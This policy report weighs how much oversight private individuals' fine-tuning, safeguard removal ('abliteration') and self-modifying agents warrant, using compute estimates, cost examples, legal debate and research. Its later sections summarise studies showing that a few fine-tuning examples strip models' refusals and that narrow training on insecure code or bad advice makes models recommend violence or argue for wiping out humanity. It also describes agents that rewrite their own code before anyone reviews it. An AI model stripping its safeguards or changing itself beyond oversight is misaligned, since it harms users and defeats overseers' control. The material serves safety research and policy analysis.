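# Risk-proportionate oversight of fine-tuning and self-modification of AI systems by private users

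## What private users change in AI systems, and what oversight means

Risk-proportionate oversight is the principle that outside control over an activity should grow with the harm the activity could do. In AI, most rules so far apply to companies that train frontier models, the most capable models of their time. But individuals now also shape how AI systems behave. They download models, train them further on home computers, remove their safety training, publish the altered copies and run programs that rewrite their own code. Whether such changes call for less oversight than training a frontier model depends first on what people are changing.

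### Weights, open models and fine-tuning

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of parameters that training adjusts and that represent what the model knows. During training, a computer runs trillions of words of text through the model, compares its guess at each next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. As safeguards, the developer then usually trains the model further to refuse harmful requests, and often adds filters that screen inputs and outputs. The trained refusals are stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, so someone who can change the weights can also change the refusals.

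Anthropic keeps the weights of its closed Claude models on machines it controls. Customers send and receive text, and the company can look for misuse and ban accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and change the weights. CBS News notes that once the weights are on a private computer, outsiders have a much harder time seeing how anyone uses them.

Fine-tuning is the most common way of changing a model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, define it as further training after the main run, typically on a much smaller set of data and often to bring out particular abilities. The procedure is the same as in the main run, but shorter. For example, someone who wants a model to write like a Victorian correspondent trains it on a few thousand Victorian letters, which shifts its weights toward that style. Williams and colleagues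 call anyone who alters another party's model a "downstream developer", whether a hobbyist or a multinational. This report uses "modifier" instead, and a private modifier is an individual who alters a model outside a business.

### Why a home computer is enough

Memory used to be the obstacle to private users fine-tuning a model on their own computers. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and for each one the computer has to hold in memory the weight, the correction it is about to apply, and two running averages that the usual training method keeps. This takes roughly 12 bytes per weight, or 96 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights, while a gaming graphics card typically has between 8 and 32 gigabytes.

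Adapters let users modify a model without retraining all its weights. The original weights stay frozen, and the user trains only a small set of added ones. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights are arranged in large grids, and one grid might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds a correction to the grid, which it builds by multiplying two thin grids, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096. Only the thin grids need training, and together they hold 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as the full grid.

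LoRA cut the number of weights to train in GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, by a factor of about ten thousand and still appeared to match full fine-tuning, according to *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023). The frozen weights still take up memory, but quantization can shrink them by storing each number less precisely, for instance in 4 bits instead of 16. The paper cites work in which the two techniques together reduced the memory for fine-tuning 15-fold. That would bring the 96 gigabytes above down to a little over 6, which fits on a modest gaming card.

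Finding a suitable model takes no expertise either. Since June 2026, visitors to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, have been able to filter its catalogue by graphics card or laptop chip to see only models that will run on their own machine (Hugging Face, 2026). The largest open models of 2026 have up to 2.78 trillion parameters, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of the site's August report. Even at 4 bits per weight, a model of that size fills about 1.4 terabytes, so a private user who wants to alter one will generally have to rent hardware. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized model that is among the most popular on the site, takes about 14 gigabytes at the same precision.

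### How much computing a home fine-tune takes

Several laws measure training by the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP, that it uses. A standard estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. Text that goes through the model twice counts twice. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. One multiplication and one addition happen while the model makes its prediction, and about four more operations happen while the computer works backwards to find the corrections.

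Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 10 million tokens of new text, about 7.5 million English words:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (10^7) = 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP

Suppose the graphics card performs 5 × 10^13 operations per second, a reasonable assumption for a good gaming card. The job then takes 9,600 seconds, or two hours and forty minutes. Training an adapter instead would shorten it by perhaps a third, since the computer would not need to calculate corrections for the frozen weights.

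Several laws set the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 FLOP. The home job uses about 200 million times less compute, and the same card would need about 63,000 years to reach the threshold.

This comparison, however, leaves out the model that the modifier started from. If the original developer trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, that run took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, one and a half million times as much as the fine-tuning. The modifier gets the benefit of all that computing by downloading the model. A rule that counts only the modifier's own FLOP will therefore treat the same fine-tuning very differently from a rule that counts all the FLOP in the model's history.

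### Changes to the software, and changes an agent makes to itself

Some changes to weights involve no training. In "abliteration", a modifier edits the weights directly so that the model stops refusing requests. Modifiers can also merge models. Chan and colleagues describe researchers who combined a model fine-tuned on a language with another fine-tuned on a task, and got a model that could do the task in that language. The formula above gives zero, or close to it, for both methods.

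It also gives zero for any change people make to the software around a model. Williams and colleagues distinguish a model's internals (its weights) from its externals, which include the written instructions that steer the model and the programs, known as scaffolding, that connect it to tools or to other models. A short program can pass a model's output to a web browser or a command line, feed the result back in, and repeat until a task is done. This turns a chatbot into an agent, a system that acts over many steps, without changing the weights. Other software generates a dozen answers to a question and keeps the best.

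A self-modifying agent is an AI system that changes its own code, instructions, memory or weights while it runs. An agent that can write files can rewrite its own instructions or source code, and one with access to a graphics card can start a fine-tuning job on records of its own past work. A person could make the same changes by hand, but an agent's changes can take effect before anyone has looked at them, and the altered system then makes the next change.

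### How many people modify models

Nobody has counted private modifiers, but counts of published models are easier to find. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 public models in late October 2026, many of them originals or plain copies. A table on Hugging Face from around the middle of that year sorts modified models by the developer of the original. The entries for the 20 developers whose models people modify most add up to about 424,000 modified models. About 226,000 of these are adapters, 167,000 are other fine-tunes, and most of the rest are compressed copies.

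Counts of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, the most common starting point, depend heavily on the method of counting. In March, Hugging Face (2026) found more than 113,000 derivatives, but over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, listed 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. At that rate the total would pass 170,000 by the end of November, which matches the figure for the autumn report in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026).

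The number of people who modify models is harder to estimate than the number of models. When Nvidia announced in September that it would buy Hugging Face, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the site's community at more than 18 million developers, researchers and creators, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA é próximo* (2026). That number includes people who only download, and a single enthusiast may upload hundreds of variants. These figures can only narrow the number of people who publish modified models to somewhere between tens of thousands and a few million. Some uploading is now automated. 凤凰网 reports that in September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of the site's new repositories, the folders that hold a model, dataset or application.

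Most published models are rarely downloaded: according to The AI Wire, 85.6% have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. A duty on everyone who publishes a model would therefore fall mainly on people with hardly any audience. Modifiers also often build on one another's work. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models and found sprawling lines of descent, along which documentation tends to get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. The latest modifier may be several steps removed from the original developer and may know little about the changes made in between.

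None of these counts includes models that people alter and keep to themselves.

### Forms of outside oversight

Oversight here means that someone other than the person making a change, usually a public authority or a court, controls that change. It has seven main forms, from lightest to heaviest.

| Form | What it asks of the modifier |
| --- | --- |
| None | Nothing specific to the change. Ordinary law still covers what the person does with the model. |
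| Liability after harm | Nothing in advance, but a court can order the modifier to pay if the model injures someone. |
| Labelling | To state that the model is a modified one and what it derives from, or to mark its output as made by AI. |
| Registration | To tell an authority that the model exists and who is responsible for it. |
| Testing | To check the model for dangerous abilities or lost safeguards, and record or hand over the results. |
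| Prior approval | To wait for permission before making or releasing the change. |
| Prohibition | Not to make or release the change at all. |

The order reflects how early and how firmly an outsider intervenes, which does not always match the burden on the individual. A hobbyist without insurance may fear an open-ended lawsuit more than a registration form, and a serious safety test can cost more than most individuals can afford. Chan and colleagues point out that such tests may need experts from many fields over a long period, and that it is hard to make scattered, possibly anonymous developers pay for them.

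The duty also does not have to fall on the modifier. Williams and colleagues discuss requiring the original developer to build in protections or limit possible modifications. They also consider voluntary guidance, which would sit between the first two rows of the table. Websites that host models have their own rules. Hugging Face removed a modified version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, for breaking its content policy, according to Qazinform's *Download AI models before it’s too late*.

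### Five example modifications

Five cases, all within reach of a private person, serve as test cases for each set of rules.

1. Someone fine-tunes a language model on their own letters, so that it drafts in their style, and keeps it at home.
2. Someone removes the safeguards from a strong open model and keeps the copy for private research.
3. Someone makes the same model as in example 2 and publishes it.
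4. Someone fine-tunes an image generator and publishes the result online.
5. Someone runs an agent at home that edits its own code and retrains a small model overnight.

Example 1 takes less computing than the case calculated above. A million words of letters is about 1.3 million tokens, and one pass over them with the 8-billion-parameter model takes some twenty minutes. Examples 2 and 3 may take next to no training if the modifier uses abliteration. Such models are not rare, and CBS News found more than 8,000 on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". Example 4 usually means an adapter. The Hugging Face table lists 38,823 modified versions of Black Forest Labs' image generators, of which 37,779 are adapters. The agent in example 5 uses the most computing. Eight hours on the same card come to 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, enough to train a billion-parameter model on 240 million tokens. A threshold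 of 10^26 FLOP is about 70 million times higher.

Ranking by computing can therefore place the model that drafts letters above the published model with no safeguards. Examples 2 and 3 use the same amount of computing because their weights are identical, and the only difference is that example 3 was uploaded. Uploading also makes a change visible. An authority could find examples 3 and 4 by searching a website, but it would learn of the other three only if the owner came forward, something went wrong, or it had a way to inspect private computers.

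## The argument for lighter oversight of small modifications, and the objections

People who think private modifiers should face less oversight than frontier developers mostly rely on some version of this reasoning:

1. Oversight of an activity should match the harm that the oversight can prevent.
2. Most changes that private people make to AI models add little risk.
3. A review costs about the same for a small change as for a large one, so it weighs most on individuals.
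4. Checking what people do on home computers would require intrusive surveillance.

If all four premises hold, most private modifications should face less oversight than the training of a frontier model. A few could still face strict rules, provided someone can identify them. Much of the disagreement is about whether it is possible to identify them.

### Proportionality and marginal risk

Courts in the European Union and many individual countries already require control to match harm, through the proportionality test. When an authority restricts what people may do, the measure must be suitable (able to achieve its aim), necessary (no milder measure would work as well) and not excessive (its burden does not outweigh its benefit).

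The same rule can be proportionate for some modifications and not for others. For example, a rule that everyone must get approval before fine-tuning a model is barely suitable for the person training a model on their own letters (example 1), because there is hardly any harm to prevent. For the person publishing a strong model without safeguards (example 3), approval might prevent real harm, so the next question is whether a milder measure would be enough, such as having the hosting website take the model down.

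Whether a change adds "little risk" depends on what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) calls this added risk "marginal risk" and sets out six steps for assessing it. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then sets out the evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

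The results differ by type of harm. The paper notes that a model that repeats facts about pathogens from Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk, while fine-tuning an image model to make sexual images of a particular person creates a new one. It also cites two 2024 studies in which language models gave would-be attackers no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. Those studies tested much weaker models than today's, so they are poor evidence about a strong open model in late 2026. The method still works, though. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of abliterated models, so another copy of one adds almost no risk, but the first abliterated copy of a new and much stronger model could add a lot.

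### The cost of reviews and of surveillance

A few hours of fine-tuning on a gaming card use roughly a kilowatt-hour of electricity, which costs less than a dollar. A $500 review would cost more than a thousand times as much. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimated that renting enough computing for a run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million at the prices of the time, and the same review would add at most 0.0005% to that. Individuals also lack lawyers and compliance staff, and *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) notes that they may be unwilling or unable to meet transparency duties designed for large companies.

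This premise is weaker for published models than for private ones. A hosting website could automatically run a set of test questions on every upload for far less than $500, with no work from the modifier. Such a test would miss a lot, but review does not have to be expensive for everyone.

An authority would first have to detect that a model kept at home had been changed. One idea is to build monitoring into the chips. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), this would at least put a government-mandated security weakness into the hardware, and at worst let the government watch all AI computing on those chips. It could also push people toward an underground market. In example 1, the authority would be looking at a model trained on someone's private letters.

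*Computing Power* discusses less intrusive technology, including hardware that would report only whether a computation complied with the rules. But the paper recommends excluding consumer-scale computing from most such controls, to protect privacy and limit the concentration of power. It estimates that advanced data-centre AI chips made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a government can monitor those and leave nearly every other computer alone. It also warns that this separation may not last, because people might one day train worrying models by linking many gaming cards.

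The privacy argument works against routine checks but not against every rule that applies at home. Possessing images of child abuse is illegal in private, and police enforce that law with warrants and evidence, without inspecting every computer. A ban on some kinds of modification could be enforced the same way, though it would catch few people before they did harm. In examples 3 and 4, the modifier uploads the model, so enforcement wouldn't require looking inside a home.

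### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose private users make one million modifications a year and each review costs $500. Reviewing them all costs $500 million. Suppose also that the modifications together cause an average of 0.1 serious events a year, each event does $1 billion of damage, and review prevents half of that damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, of which review prevents $50 million, a tenth of what the reviews cost.

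Now suppose that 1% of the modifications carry all the risk and an authority can tell which ones. It reviews only those 10,000 changes, for $5 million, and still prevents $50 million of damage. The table also includes the case where a single event costs $100 billion.

| Who gets reviewed | Damage per event | Cost of review | Expected damage prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | $1 billion | $500 million | $50 million |
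| The risky 1% | $1 billion | $5 million | $50 million |
| Everyone | $100 billion | $500 million | $5 billion |
| The risky 1% | $100 billion | $5 million | $5 billion |

With these numbers, universal review breaks even when an event costs $10 billion. If an event costs more, universal review is better than no review, but targeted review provides the same benefit at a hundredth of the cost.

The comparison changes if the sorting is imperfect. Reviewing everyone instead of only the chosen 1% costs an extra $495 million. If an event costs $1 billion, the extra reviews can never pay for themselves, because review prevents only $50 million in losses in total. If an event costs $100 billion, they pay for themselves if the chosen 1% contains less than about 90% of the risk. The argument for lighter oversight of most people therefore depends on accurate sorting, and the sorting has to be more accurate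 when the possible disaster is larger.

The result also depends on how much damage review prevents. People who plan to do harm are the least likely to submit their models. If review prevented 5% of the damage instead of half, reviewing everyone would break even only if each event caused $100 billion in damage. But an automatic check that cost $1 and prevented a tenth as much damage as a full review would be worth running on every modification even in the $1 billion case, because it would cost $1 million in total and prevent $5 million of damage. The example therefore supports light oversight of ordinary modifications, which can include cheap checks, more than it supports no oversight.

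### Rare catastrophes

Critics of exemptions say the worst outcomes dominate any such calculation. A single engineered pandemic could do more damage than all the scams and fake images combined, and nobody has the data to say whether the yearly chance is one in ten or one in ten thousand. *Computing Power* accepts that regulators should usually act after harm has occurred, through fines and penalties, but makes an exception for harm too large for anyone to compensate for. With private individuals, this problem starts well below catastrophe. A hobbyist with $50,000 in savings cannot pay for $1 million of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent.

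The objection shows that liability alone is not enough, but not that every user needs a review. If the possible disaster is larger, reviewing dangerous modifications becomes more valuable, but someone who fine-tunes a model to write letters still contributes almost none of the risk. The objection justifies reviewing everyone only if sorting modifications by risk misses much of the danger.

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones and argues that this gives time to notice a danger and prepare. The post offers this mainly as reassurance about AI systems seizing control, and finds misuse by people more troubling. Six months is also a short time for preparations such as stockpiling vaccines.

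### Small risks that add up

In the invented example, the average modification carries $100 of expected damage. No sensible authority would pursue anyone over $100, yet the total expected damage is $100 million a year. An authority that judges each modification separately could approve all of them without noticing the total.

Assessing marginal risk has a related weakness. If analysts compare each new model with whatever is already online, every release can look harmless while overall risk rises. If each of fifty releases raises the risk by 2% over the one before, the risk after the fiftieth is about 2.7 times what it was at the start. One remedy is to compare each new model with what was available on a fixed date as well as with what is available now.

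Risks that are small individually can also be linked. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warn that when many applications are built on a few base models, one flaw can cause failures in all of them at once. A flaw in Alibaba's Qwen, for example, could spread to the many models built on it. The original developer can publish a fix, but everyone downstream has to choose to install it.

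Supporters of lighter oversight can accept all this and still object to individual reviews. When harm comes from the sum of many small contributions, it usually takes less work to act at a point they share, such as the hosting website or the original developer. One fix to Qwen would do more than inspecting each of its derivatives. But someone still has to track the totals, which would be difficult if small modifications were exempt from all reporting.

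### Sorting changes in advance

Even a careful user may not know how a change has affected the model. Tse and colleagues note that ordinary, harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. The person in example 1 could end up with a model that refuses less often, without intending it or finding out.

Accidentally removing a model's safeguards on a private computer matters less than it seems to, because anyone who wants a model without safeguards can download one, so the owner gains almost nothing new. The danger increases when the model reaches other people, who may assume its safeguards still work. An authority can therefore sort some modifications by risk using facts it can observe, such as whether the modified model has been published and how capable the original was, without predicting the effect of each change.

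Regulators in other fields have tried sorting by risk for decades, with mixed results. In Britain, a 2005 government review by the businessman Philip Hampton urged inspectors to concentrate on risky businesses and visit the rest much less. Two years later the bank Northern Rock suffered a run by its depositors. The financial regulator had considered the bank unlikely to fail and had allowed three years between full assessments. The legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, who have studied how regulators treat activities with low ratings, point out that low risks can build up and that a low-risk site can become a high-risk one. Inspectors who never visit a site also collect no evidence that its low rating is wrong, so the rating tends to stay in place.

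The usual remedy is to inspect a random sample of the cases rated low-risk. In the invented example, reviewing a random 1% of the 990,000 modifications outside the risky group would cost just under $5 million. If one in a thousand of those modifications were dangerous, the sample would turn up about ten, enough for the authority to see that its sorting was failing. Random checks are easy to run on published models, but running them on home computers would bring back the surveillance problem.

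### Releases that nobody can recall, and evasion

Once an altered model is public, neither the modifier nor the original developer can withdraw every copy. Tse and colleagues add that a single malicious modification can reach many users, so the effort behind a change doesn't reliably predict its effects. They conclude that developers of open models should set more conservative triggers for concern before release than developers of closed models, who can still restrict access afterwards.

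This is a good reason to treat examples 2 and 3 differently even though the weights are identical. Example 2 is still not safe, since the owner can upload the file in minutes or someone can steal it. But the case for acting before publication is much stronger than the case for acting before fine-tuning.

Its strength depends on the model. In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, proposes that a government should block a release only if it is clear both that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than move the model to another country or website. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, though he thought it was only a matter of time. Buytaert has the original developer's release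 in mind, but the same test suits example 3. An abliterated copy of an old model would meet neither condition for blocking.

Exemptions also give people a reason to arrange their work so that it qualifies. A company could split one large fine-tune into ten small ones and merge the results, or have an individual publish the model on its behalf. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that analysts see American export controls' exemption for already public weights as a loophole. Regulators can prevent some of this by counting related changes together and checking who paid for the work. They cannot prevent all of it, but abolishing the exemption would not do so either, because people who would cheat to qualify would probably also ignore a universal duty to register. Honest hobbyists would then carry most of the burden.

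### Whether weights are protected speech

In the United States, oversight of published models may also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to rules that require permission before publication, so if weights count as speech, requiring prior approval for example 3 would be very hard to defend.

The argument goes back to the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. A panel of federal appeal judges ruled that his source code was speech, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court withdrew that opinion for a rehearing that was never completed, so it has no legal force, but other courts have followed its reasoning. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024)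 describes two later cases. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court applied the First Amendment to a program for unlocking DVDs but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did rather than at any message.

Rozenshtein argues that model weights, unlike source code, are not speech. He reasons that nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code, and that the main use of weights is to make a machine act. He borrows an analogy from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, in which handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to show how it works but does not make padlocks speech. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise treats sharing weights as conduct, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*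 (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms but not the weights.

Others disagree, to different degrees. An essay in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech", which would subject any restriction to the strictest review. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, that weights may have some constitutional protection without this ruling out safety laws. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, defends protection for AI outputs, partly on the grounds that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. That right matters for weights too, since people cannot receive the output of a model they are not allowed to run.

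Rozenshtein concedes that limiting the sharing of weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models, but he argues that most users reach models through the cloud and do not need the weights. That is true of ChatGPT's users, but private modifiers cannot work without the weights, so his argument is weakest for them. He is probably right, though, that weights as such are not speech.

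No court has decided how the First Amendment applies to AI model weights. In June, SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) reported that a lawsuit over the government's export order against Anthropic's models made no First Amendment argument. In October, Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) still called the matter unclear, but advised lawmakers to build free-speech protections into any licensing system. Registration or after-the-fact liability would carry less legal risk than requiring prior approval.

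### State "right to compute" laws

Montana has gone further than the courts. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) allows state and local government to restrict the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". It defines computing resources to include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so it covers fine-tuning a model on a gaming graphics card.

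The test resembles proportionality but is tougher on the government. The government's interest must be "of the highest order", and there must be no less restrictive way to achieve it. A Montana rule that required a licence for example 1 would almost certainly fail. The published image generator in example 4 is a harder case. The Act lists protecting people from someone who knowingly distributes deepfakes as a compelling interest, but a generator is not a deepfake. The list also doesn't include weapons or mass casualties, the main worry in example 3, but it is explicitly open-ended, and it is hard to imagine a court denying that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. The state would still have to show that its rule was necessary.

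The phrase "lawful purposes" can be read in two ways, and the Act's text does not make clear which is right. If Montana made it a crime to publish models without safeguards, prosecutors could argue that the purpose was no longer lawful and the Act did not apply. A defendant could reply that the Act counts "any law" as a government action, so the new criminal law would have to pass the Act's test.

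The Act also does not override federal law, and a later legislature can repeal it. Advocates sometimes describe it inaccurately. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) says it requires a shutdown mechanism and a yearly risk review, but the enacted text contains neither. It requires only a risk management policy, and only where AI controls critical infrastructure.

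Few states have followed. The Mackinac Center listed bills in Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina in March 2026. New Hampshire's did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts bills for state lawmakers, promotes a model version, the *Right to Compute Act*. ALEC warns in its toolkit for lawmakers that risk-tiered compliance mandates could raise barriers to entry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). ALEC is therefore wary even of rules scaled to risk if they add paperwork.

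### Concentration of power

Some people who modify models care less about cost or privacy than about who controls AI. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for abliterating models, objects that a handful of companies decide what is acceptable. He told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structure forever" (WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*). Buytaert argues more modestly that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy may protect them from competition without making anyone safer.

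The modest version is convincing because review has a fixed cost. A $500 fee or a 40-page form would stop many hobbyists and no large company. The claim about permanent power is much harder to support. Private modifiers can change how a model behaves, but they depend on companies such as Alibaba to keep releasing models worth changing. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* finds that open models let more people decide what a model may do and can reduce concentration among model developers, but probably not in the markets for computing and specialised chips.

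The concern about power also applies to the cheaper alternatives to individual review. If the law makes hosting websites check every upload, those websites decide which modified models the public can find. Most of that power would go to Hugging Face, which Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, plans to buy.

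## What small modifications have been shown to do

The argument for lighter oversight depends heavily on the premise that most private changes to AI models add little risk. Since 2023, researchers have tested parts of this premise by making small changes to models and measuring how they behave afterwards, and have found that the size of a change is a poor predictor of its effects.

### Ten examples and twenty cents

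Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early experiment, reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune through the company's servers, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They gave each model 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

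Fine-tuning on ten examples of a model complying with harmful requests raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama 2. With fifty examples, Llama 2's rate reached 80.3%. OpenAI charged less than $0.20 to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten examples.

If each example was about 300 tokens long, five passes over ten examples with a 7-billion-parameter model take about 6.3 × 10^14 FLOP, or 13 seconds at the speed of the gaming card described earlier. That is about 760 times less computing than the harmless job of two hours and forty minutes calculated in the first section.

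Screening the training data would not have stopped this. The team also wrote ten examples with no offensive content, and none of the moderation tools they tried flagged them. Fine-tuning on these examples raised the harmfulness rate to as high as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama 2.

Both models are more than three years old, and a model's willingness to answer doesn't show how dangerous its answers are. But the result has held up in one respect. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that tamper-resistant training can at most make undoing them more laborious.

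### Damage from harmless data

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models as a well-meaning user would, on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. One pass over Alpaca raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Dolly raised the rates slightly less, to 23.9% and 12.1%. More aggressive training settings than Meta recommended generally increased harmfulness further. Mixing in a few hundred examples of refusals helped, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate after Alpaca was still about 20%.

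A likely explanation is that training only on helpful answers makes a model more likely to comply with any request. *DataShield* (2026) supports this with evidence that harmless fine-tuning made models more compliant overall without reducing their ability to recognise harmful requests.

The damage can also occur where the user would not think to check. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI-written code, includes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder on text unrelated to programming. The models then wrote code that worked as well as before but had more security holes. Hazardous text increased the number of vulnerabilities by 34%, more than twice the effect of harmless text.

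These results suggest that someone who trains a model on their own letters (example 1) would get a model a little more obliging than the original, although none of the experiments used letters. Weakened safeguards matter far more when other people use the model. Qi and colleagues imagine someone who fine-tunes a model into a chatbot for high school students and trusts the original safeguards without checking that they still work.

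### Narrow training with broad effects

In the studies so far, fine-tuning made models more willing to do what users asked. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect in a paper called "Emergent Misalignment". They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it recommended violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. "Misaligned" means acting against the intentions of a model's developers and users, and "emergent" refers to the spread from one narrow task to behaviour in general.

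The size of the effect depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had picked because they produced interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Betley's team ran two controls. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect. It seems to matter what the training data imply about the character of whoever is answering, and someone who secretly adds security holes to a stranger's program probably has bad intentions.

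In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same pattern outside programming. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Bad advice in each field produced broad misalignment, while good advice did not. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than blatantly wrong advice. The team also identified a pattern of activity inside the model that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

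In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the code experiment on four models. They used the original eight questions and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully aligned.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
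| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code did far more damage than fine-tuning on secure code in all four models. But the secure code also lowered Qwen3's score by eleven points, so even a harmless control can have side effects.

### Which models and which data

These four models are too large for a home computer. Schreiber and Goldstein tested twelve open models of many sizes, each with two training runs on secure code and two on insecure code. Only two became consistently misaligned, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in one run out of two. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models (a correlation of 0.67). If this is right, private users mostly work with models too small to be affected.

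Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link with size. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen sets of data and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, using 3,202 test questions. To compare behaviours that start from different levels, they divided each increase by the room left for it:

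shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived 20% of the time before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the shift would be 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Zero means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Averaged over behaviours and sets of data, the shifts were:

| Model | Average shift |
| --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
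| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

The number at the end of each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no shift.

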